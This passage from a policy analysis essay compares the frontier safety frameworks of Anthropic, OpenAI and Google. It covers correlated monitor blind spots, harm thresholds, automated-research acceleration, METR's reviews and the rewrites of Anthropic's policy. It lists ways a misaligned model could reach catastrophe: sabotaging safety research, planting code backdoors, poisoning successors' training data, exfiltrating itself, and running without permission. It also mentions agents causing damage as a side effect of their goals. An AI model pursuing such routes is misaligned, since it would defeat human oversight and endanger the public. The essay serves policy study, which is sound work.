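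Shared mistakes also weaken safeguards. When three AI monitors each miss 5% of attacks, all three will miss about one attack in 8,000 if their misses are independent, but one in 20 if they are copies that miss the same attacks. According to thezvi, Anthropic's main monitors for the agents its staff use are Claude models watching other Claude models, so it matters how much their blind spots overlap.

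### What counts as the system under test?

OpenAI aims to test each model with "the best presently-available scaffolds" and treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do. Its framework also covers any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, even one used only internally. On a natural reading, that includes a team of 10,000 agents. But OpenAI's testing rules don't specify how many agents to run together or whether to combine different models. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.

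Google comes closest to assessing systems. It tries to test a model as people are likely to use it, with software and computing power added to suit each threat. It also expects any acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows". Google gives this as a reason not to protect the weights at very high cost at that level, since a thief would get the model without the rest of the system. By the same reasoning, testing the model alone would underestimate how much it could speed up research.

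Anthropic collects evidence for each model that a Risk Report covers, though it may analyse similar models together. Collecting evidence model by model matters less for its automated-research threshold, which concerns the combined effect of its models on research, however many agents do the work. The weapons thresholds refer to "AI systems", which could include a team of agents, but a company would still have to test such a team.

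Testing teams of agents takes a lot of compute: a single pass through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios with Opus 5 teams used about 3.4 billion tokens. No company could test every arrangement its customers might invent, but each could at least test the largest teams it uses itself. Each framework covers only the models of the company that wrote it, so nobody has a clear duty to test how one company's agents behave among another's.

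### Which harms make the list?

The companies also disagree about which harms need a threshold:

| Harm | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked Category | Three tiers | Critical and Tracked levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research Category | Listed, but the tiers focus on biological and chemical threats | Critical and Tracked levels |
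| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Tracked Category | Three tiers | Critical level |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in April 2025 | Listed, without defined tiers | Critical level, exploratory |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked Category | Part of "loss of control" | Critical levels |
| Misaligned AI | Threshold | Research Categories | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Tracked level |

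The frameworks differ most strikingly on cyberattacks. OpenAI's cyber threshold is the one that Astra triggered, and Anthropic has no equivalent. Anthropic reserves its policy for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deals with others through its usage rules and research on social effects. thezvi understands the argument that hacking may not be catastrophic enough by itself, but finds the omission odd and thinks Anthropic has to deal with the risk in practice.

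Anthropic's decisions support thezvi's point. It delayed the general release of Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skill. In August it raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Both decisions were sensible, but no cyber threshold required them, and another company with the same policy could have released the model.

OpenAI has the most explicit criteria for listing a harm, with five conditions for a Tracked Category. Google chooses areas where its early research suggests that significant or severe risks are most likely, and keeps looking for others. Anthropic's policy has no general test, but each Risk Report must explain how the company chose which threats to cover and must include at least those with thresholds.

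The companies treat manipulation differently, which shows how much these choices matter. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025 because the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm, and said many of them needed society-wide solutions. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a Critical level for models with powerful manipulative abilities. OpenAI's compliance document now lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand. Under that approach, OpenAI would probably discover a manipulative model only after a manipulation campaign had begun.

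Google thinks it can measure at least part of this danger beforehand. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests involving people (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In a study described by Google DeepMind (2026), researchers record people's attitudes, randomly assign each person to a model that may steer them or to a group without AI, and then measure their attitudes and behaviour again. This measures changes of mind in an experiment, which are weak evidence about an election.

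Whether a harm is measurable depends partly on whether anyone has developed a test for it, so OpenAI's rule can exclude a harm simply because nobody has worked on it. OpenAI replies that its Research Categories exist to develop the missing tests, which is a fair answer if harms do move up from there.

Nuclear weapons are a hard case for this rule. OpenAI keeps the risk in the Research group and says that nobody can fully study it outside a classified setting, but secrecy does not make the weapons less destructive. OpenAI also has a good reason to give the risk less attention, because anyone building a bomb would still need fissile material and specialised equipment.

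### Harms that cross the categories

A harm can also fall between two listed ones. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that frameworks keep their categories too separate, and gives four scenarios for which they lack explicit triggers and plans:

- a cyberattack disrupts the safety procedures of biological laboratories;
- people use large numbers of AI agents to commit crimes or help with them;
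- a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is;
- long conversations with AI models cause serious psychological harm to vulnerable people.

The criticism is somewhat overstated, because OpenAI has a Research Category for models that can survive and replicate on their own, and it warns that a model good at hacking could disable the safeguards against every other risk. The laboratory scenario is a better example of a gap. A cyber team might rate the attack as moderate because it affects few computers, while a biology team looks only at whether the model can help someone make a pathogen.

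Psychological harm is a problem for a different reason. If a product had 500 million users and gravely harmed one in 100,000, it would harm 5,000 people, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But this might not meet the condition that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because the company could change the product once it noticed the harm. Treating such harm differently is reasonable as long as someone is counting the cases.

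Companies can't solve this by listing every combination of harms, since four harms make six pairs and twenty make 190. Mengesha proposes that an independent panel choose scenarios and that AI companies, cloud providers and governments file their planned responses with a public authority. The list of scenarios would still be incomplete, but companies would no longer decide alone what to leave out.

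### Is Anthropic's threat modelling sufficient?

Threat modelling means working out in advance the specific ways a system could cause harm. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic made an explicit claim about its own: "Threat modeling is sufficient." The claim is part of its case that misaligned models pose a low risk. As thezvi reports, Anthropic considered eight pathways to catastrophe. A model could

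1. do poor work on safety research in general;
2. undermine particular safety projects;
3. plant backdoors in code to help future misaligned models;
4. poison those models' training data;
5. copy itself out of the company and operate on its own;
6. keep running inside the company without permission;
7. undermine research at other AI developers;
8. undermine decisions in major governments.

thezvi considers the list useful and necessary, but objects to treating it as sufficient. Developers judge an AI model on a "held-out" test set, examples it did not see in training, because good results on familiar examples may not carry over to new ones. Anthropic's eight pathways are familiar examples in this sense. The company knew about them when it designed its defences, so its success against them is weak evidence about a ninth. thezvi also suspects that some of the arguments take the clearest form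 of a danger, find a reason why that form is unlikely, and then dismiss the danger as a whole.

The threat model also leaves out mistakes, because it is about intentional harm. thezvi thinks most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach was a side effect of agents pursuing something else. The Anthropic agent that deleted jobs, apparently by mistake, would not fit any of the eight pathways either.

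Anthropic's claim is easier to defend if it applies only to catastrophes that misaligned models could cause now. Such a catastrophe would probably require a model to escape control, corrupt its successors or influence a powerful institution, and the eight pathways cover most of the ways a model could do these things. This is a good reason to think the remaining risk is small. But it doesn't justify calling the list sufficient, because accidents can also weaken the controls Anthropic relies on.

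The list also affects what Anthropic notices. Its monitors look for anything that contributes to the eight pathways, along with broader signs such as deception and sabotage. thezvi suggests that they should also flag anything unexplained. This would add to the work of the researchers, who review about 50 cases a week by hand, but it could reveal a harm nobody had imagined.

### The case for a short list

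Every harm with a threshold needs a threat model, tests, safeguards and people who understand them, so a company with thirty thresholds might test all of them badly. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and OpenAI sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get enough attention.

More thresholds also mean more false alarms. If each test wrongly signals danger for 5% of safe models, and the errors are independent, a safe model has about a 19% chance of setting off at least one of four tests. With twenty tests, the chance is about 64%. Staff who investigate a false alarm for most new models will soon expect false alarms.

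These are good reasons for having few thresholds, but a company can still watch for other harms. It can look for unexplained behaviour, record near misses, and count injuries or losses whatever their cause. These signs can reveal a harm nobody predicted, but most appear only after something has started to go wrong, so they are more useful for harms that build up slowly than for those that could become catastrophic within hours.

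## What if AI research speeds up faster than the review schedule?

Frameworks rely on a company having enough time between one level of danger and the next to test a model, write up the results, get someone to check them and build the next safeguard. Much of this is human work that takes weeks or months. If AI models speed up the research that produces their successors, models may reach the next level while people are still reviewing the last one.

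Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of acceleration in AI research. On 10 November 2026 it disclosed that it had met the threshold, and METR thinks Anthropic may already have met it by mid-July.

### Growth between two reports

Of the three main frameworks, only Anthropic's schedules regular risk reviews. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report covers its models and activities up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. When an outside organisation reviews a report, Anthropic asks it to comment within 30 days. A change the day after one report's cut-off could therefore take about seven months to appear in the next report, and another month to receive outside comment.

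A powerful new model should be covered sooner, in one of the separate analyses that Anthropic must produce between reports. But for an internal model, the 30-day limit begins only once the company determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination.

How much can change in the meantime depends on the pace of progress. In the example Anthropic gives in its policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. If progress runs at *k* times that pace, the growth over *m* months is

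9^(*km*/12).

| Pace of progress | Growth in 12 months | In 3 months | In 6 months | In 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 1.3 times normal | 17-fold | 2-fold | 4.2-fold | 6.7-fold |
| Twice normal | 81-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 19-fold |
| Three times normal | 729-fold | 5.2-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold |

These figures give only a rough idea of how far a report can fall behind, because a model with nine times the effective compute is not nine times as dangerous. At the doubled pace, Anthropic would have to publish a report every three months, the shortest interval in its range, to limit the growth in effective compute between reports to threefold.

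Faster research also leaves less time to build safeguards. Suppose the higher of two danger levels takes ten times as much effective compute to reach as the lower, and its safeguard takes nine months to build. At the normal pace the company has about twelve and a half months, which is enough, but at the doubled pace it has just over six, which is not.

However, frequent reviews can take time away from improving the tests. Anthropic's first policy had a three-month cycle, which the company lengthened to six months in 2024 because teams were running tests often when they could have been making them better. Unlike the present calendar, the 2024 rule also adjusted to the pace of progress. It triggered an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so if progress had doubled in speed, the time between assessments would have fallen from about seven and a half months to less than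 four.

OpenAI and Google tie their reviews mainly to deployment and release, so reviews become more frequent if faster research leads to more releases. That may not happen if a company keeps its best models for its own researchers, although both frameworks require checks before some internal uses. Google also relies on its alert thresholds being triggered before a model reaches a Critical level. With assessments six months apart, an alert threshold set a factor of three below that level in effective compute would be just early enough at the normal pace. At the doubled pace, a model could pass both the alert threshold and the Critical level between assessments.

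### Two ways to meet the threshold

Anthropic's automated-research threshold applies in principle to any field where sudden progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now the company assesses only AI research, because AI models are probably strongest there and because faster AI research could make all the other dangers arrive sooner.

The first way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace its whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost. The second way is acceleration, which has three conditions:

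- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The doubling must hold against both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
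- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

If the rate of progress doubles, two years of progress happen in one, so ninefold annual growth becomes 81-fold. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity is different and may add much less.

In July 2026, after the question came up in discussion, Anthropic reworded the threshold to exclude cases where progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI. The company reasoned that whatever was holding progress back might continue to offset the help from AI.

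Suppose a chip shortage would have cut growth from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI systems doing research keep it at ninefold. Half of all progress now comes from AI, since two threefold gains multiply to a ninefold one, yet Anthropic has not met the threshold. This is the right result for the review schedule, because six months still bring a threefold rise, as they did before.

The clarification is harder to defend as a way to detect how much a company depends on its models. In this example, Anthropic would rely on AI for half its progress without reaching the point at which its policy calls for a complete record of critical AI development. Its misalignment threshold covers some of that risk. But if the shortage ended and AI still doubled the pace, growth would jump to 81-fold a year, and this threshold would have given no earlier warning unless Anthropic had foreseen the jump.

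The third condition can also exclude a steady doubled pace. If Anthropic had good reason to think that progress would stay at 81-fold a year without accelerating further, it could see ninefold progress between six-monthly reports indefinitely without meeting the threshold. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI that speeds up the next round, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

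### From "not yet" to "met"

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which relied on a staff survey to argue that the risk was very low. METR objected that this argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up in AI research before full automation.

There were already signs of a speedup. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though this is a personal opinion and others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful now that code is so easy to write.

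The August Risk Report described Anthropic as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had "not yet" doubled its speed. It still rated the risk "low", but with less confidence than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

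In late October Anthropic filed a prospectus for selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares its successive versions. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Three days later METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed some 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

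The public part of the evidence is a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

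This result depends partly on unreleased models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump in early 2026 with no lasting change of pace. The data no longer fit that reading once the internal models are included. Few people outside Anthropic expected the result. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

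METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Using figures from the private report, it calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. The public would have learned more from a rounded figure of two than from "not yet".

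The estimate of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, and most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July. But the estimate was too uncertain for anyone to have ruled out a doubling. Under the rule-out standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, that uncertainty would have been enough to act on. But version 3.4 of the policy counts the acceleration only once Anthropic determines that it observes or expects a doubling.

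That determination came on 10 November, in another version of the prospectus. Anthropic said it based the conclusion on its expectations of future models and the general pace of its progress, not on anything it had seen in current models. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the later determination, which was about a trend rather than a single model.

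If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, the determination came almost four months late. At the doubled pace, effective compute grows about fourfold in that time.

### Forecasts that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations, because a trigger based on a forecast can go off earlier than one based on test scores. Test scores reflect research already done, and the company wrote in its prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". If it had waited for a clear doubling in the scores, the research behind the next models would have been well under way.

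The disadvantage is that outsiders have to trust the forecast. Anthropic did not say in the prospectus which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts of this kind but could not publish them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions also covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down.

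Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were also commercially sensitive. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and warned that the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

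The argument about helping rivals is serious, because publishing a method for faster research could shorten everybody's review time. But it applies much less to a summary figure. Anthropic could have said in August that its central estimate was just under two, and that the true figure might already have passed two, without revealing how it does research.

### What the crossing required

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or deploying models. In its policy, the company plans to:

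- carry out ambitious and possibly unconventional security projects, aimed at the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings;
- make its own red-teaming better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together;
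- report on all of this in its Risk Reports, with at least one outside review.

Most of this work takes a long time, and the policy sets no deadline for finishing it. Anthropic had begun some of it before November, so the crossing changed the status of existing plans more than it added new controls.

It is also unclear which other duties now apply. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The determination of 10 November was about expected progress, so Anthropic could meet the threshold without having a model that fits this definition. METR is currently reviewing the reports anyway, so this would matter mainly if that cooperation ended.

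Two days after the determination, Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had removed the prospectus's statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold, and said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Its next regular Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last. A determination about a particular internal model would lead to an analysis within 30 days.

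Even 30 days is a long time at the recent pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) describes the trend in METR's data as about 29 points a year on the index, which is 2.4 points in 30 days. That is the same as the gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which scored 158.91 and 161.29 according to *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (新智元, 2026).

### Reasons to expect a smaller speed-up

Some people doubt the size of the acceleration. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models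 are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

The tests also favour tasks with clear answers, and many are close to saturation. Progress on open-ended research could be slower. Still, the pace of progress would not have to double to undermine the premise about review time. At 1.63 times the normal pace, effective compute grows about sixfold in six months.

Another objection is that AI can speed up researchers' work without speeding up research progress as much. An idea that takes an afternoon to program may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

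Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both figures could be roughly right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. The argument uses the numbers in Anthropic's policy. Training compute and the efficiency of methods normally each triple in a year, which together gives 9-fold growth. If compute still triples, 81-fold growth requires methods to become 27 times as efficient. Since 27 = 3^3, this is three times the usual pace of discovery.

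Discovery in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If both matter equally, in a simple model, then

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

Tripling the pace of AI research without extra compute for experiments requires 3^2 = 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, rising to about 10 because easy discoveries run out sooner when research is faster.

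This model partly supports the sceptics, because doubling the pace of progress again, to four times normal, would require seven times the usual pace of discovery and therefore 49 times the labour. If extra labour achieved nothing once every chip was busy running experiments, the acceleration would stop altogether. But AI labour can grow far faster than a human workforce, and it may also make better use of each experiment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so the sceptics cannot check this finding.

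Institutional limits also slow research. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and a company can absorb new staff only so fast. But these limits affect reviewers at least as much as researchers. METR's investigation lasted from 12 August to 29 October, and at the doubled pace effective compute would have grown about two and a half times in that time. AI can help reviewers too, and METR used it to analyse data. But on 20 November METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported from tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

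## What if rivals go ahead, or the company rewrites its policy?

A company writes its triggers before it knows what it will have to give up to follow them. A trigger works only if, when it fires, the policy still contains the promised response and the company is free and willing to carry it out. If the company has already removed that promise, the warning sign can appear early enough and still lead to no action, without anyone breaking a rule.

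Competition is the main reason to doubt this premise. Stopping is expensive, and it may achieve little if another company sells a similar model a month later.

### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards in a domain if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

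Google has been vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It said its own adoption might depend on what others did.

Anthropic has changed its clause the most, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent measures. Since February 2026 Anthropic has started from a lower level of protection and promised more only in certain situations, which it lists in an appendix:

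| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
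| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" means past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic announced in November that it had met that threshold because of models it expects to build, so the first half of the first scenario may already apply. The second half probably doesn't, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

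The second scenario is demanding because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four competitors, and each independently had a 70% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four were careful enough would be only about 24%.

The remaining case is a close race in which at least one rival takes less care. Anthropic considers this likely enough to prepare for and gives it as the reason for restructuring the policy, but the appendix contains no promise to delay in that case. If Anthropic judged the industry's overall risk to be high and went ahead partly because of marginal risk, it would have to use its Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', say how much the comparison mattered, and list what it had done to warn the public and seek regulation.

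### When each company cites the other

Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The percentages in this example are invented. With safeguards on both models, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2% a year. An attacker needs only one unguarded model, so the chance rises to 2% if one company drops its safeguards. If both do, it is 2.1%, because a second unguarded model makes an attack only slightly easier.

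| | B keeps its safeguards | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its safeguards** | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| **A drops them** | 2.0% | 2.1% |

Once B has dropped its safeguards, A can truthfully report that dropping its own would add only 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Once A drops them too, B can make the same claim about its own model. Together they have raised the risk by 1.9 points, but their two marginal-risk figures add up to only 0.2.

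Mistaken expectations could produce the same result. If A and B each expect the other to release an unguarded model in March, both may plan to do the same. Anthropic's 2024 clause allowed this because it covered a rival that was merely on track to pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after the other developer has acted. OpenAI must also stay more protective than its rival, which limits how far safeguards could fall. If both companies had this rule, A could lower its safeguards to just above B's level, but B could not then use A's change to lower its own. Even so, the most careful company might end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

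If both companies still have their safeguards, marginal-risk reasoning favours keeping them, since dropping them would add 1.8 points. But each company has to know whether the other has kept its safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Quartz (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

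The marginal-risk argument is much weaker for accidents with misaligned models, because one company's runaway agents do not make another's any safer. If A and B each have a 1% chance of causing such a catastrophe in a year, the combined chance is just under 2%, and A can remove about half of that risk by stopping, whatever B does. Anthropic's main argument against stopping alone is instead that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This may well be right, but the effect is hard to quantify, and any company that considers itself responsible can make the same argument.

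### The rewrites

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and kept it for 13 months. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but does not have to give earlier notice.

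Many of the changes were improvements or corrections. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the choice of reviewers. The following four matter more here because each removed a commitment or changed what would set one off:

| Date | Old text | New text | Anthropic's stated reason | Was a model near the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
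| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | No such commitment | Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels | Yes. ASL-3 protections came into force two months later |
| February 2026 | Do not train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that keep risk acceptable | Delay if necessary in two competitor scenarios | A lone pause could leave less careful developers in front | Yes, but Anthropic could not tell whether models had crossed |
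| February 2026 | Lower research threshold: a model can fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work | One threshold: two years of 2018–2024 AI progress in one year | No separate reason in the announcement | Probably. Staff were assessing Opus 4.6 on a similar question |
| May 2026 | A model can "significantly help" produce novel weapons | A model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts needed | To "better track the threat model of concern" | Arguably by September; less clear in May |

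The promise to pause was the most important of these. Williams and Freund say the old text implied a pause if the protections were not ready. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might still pause outside the listed scenarios, and the policy now says the company "would strongly consider" doing so.

In its February announcement, Anthropic gave three connected reasons for the rewrite. First, it faced a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company might be unable to meet the highest standards by itself. RAND considers its top security level, meant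 to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies.

Removing the lower research threshold received less attention, but it had a more immediate effect. The old policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model reached this threshold. In February Anthropic was relying largely on its survey of 16 staff about whether Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The new policy made that question much less important, because its only research threshold was far higher. The policy still recommends that developers past the new threshold make a strong argument for safety, but Anthropic does not promise to do so itself.

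The new wording for novel weapons is more precise but harder to meet, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its experts. In the crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5.1, most participants thought they could not have done the task without the model, which sounds like significant help, but Anthropic judged that the model could not replace a top specialist. The exercise would not have settled the question under either wording, since both concern weapons rather than crops, but its results would have been harder to dismiss under the old one.

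In July, Anthropic also clarified its research threshold while its models were getting close to it. The timing looks suspicious because a company gains most from a higher threshold when its models are approaching the current one. But that is also when people first examine the wording closely and find its flaws, so the timing alone can't show whether the change was a correction or an excuse. Anthropic could have removed much of the doubt about the novel-weapons threshold by stating whether its latest model met the old wording.

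### Was the promise to pause worth keeping?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, denies that the policy was ever mainly about stopping AI development. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he lists a substantial voluntary pause as "not a core goal". The hope was that companies' voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulation if politicians took an interest, and might be the best available if politicians did not.

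Anthropic also says the policy worked in other ways. It pushed the company to build the classifiers that ASL-3 required, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning that could have moved governments to act. Calling the danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justifying deployment would not have the same effect.

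Williams and Freund became more positive about the new policy on closer reading. The old one had always had an escape clause, and they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. Keeping both the promise and the clause would have given the company a reason to call its marginal risk small even when it was not. The old rules also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had passed a threshold, because that would have triggered very costly measures. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep.

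They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it deployed models above a certain level. They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They criticised Anthropic for letting people believe the old promise was binding.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as part of growing criticism from safety researchers, some of whom argue that the company has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. According to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026), the signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to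 build it first, and the organisers cite the February decision to drop the pause. By 24 November more than a thousand people had signed, from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they may not agree on a remedy.

Anthropic did remove a commitment, as the critics say, though GovAI is right that it was weaker than it looked. They disagree about how much a conditional promise is worth. Even if Anthropic had been likely to invoke the escape clause, it would first have had to say publicly that a rival's conduct justified lowering its standards. Under the new policy, it can go ahead without stronger safeguards and doesn't need an exception to do so. The marginal-risk rules still require some explanation, but only if Anthropic judges the industry's risk to be high and relies on the marginal-risk comparison.

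Anthropic's wider defence is what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. There is some evidence that this happens. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI's chief executive said OpenAI would match the commitment.

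However, a company at the front also speeds up the field, as Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei adds that the strategy still partly works for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason not to compete for first place, and also thinks the safety practices Anthropic offers as an example are far from adequate. Rivals can also copy an evaluator programme more easily than a long pause, which costs much more.

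### When a government decides

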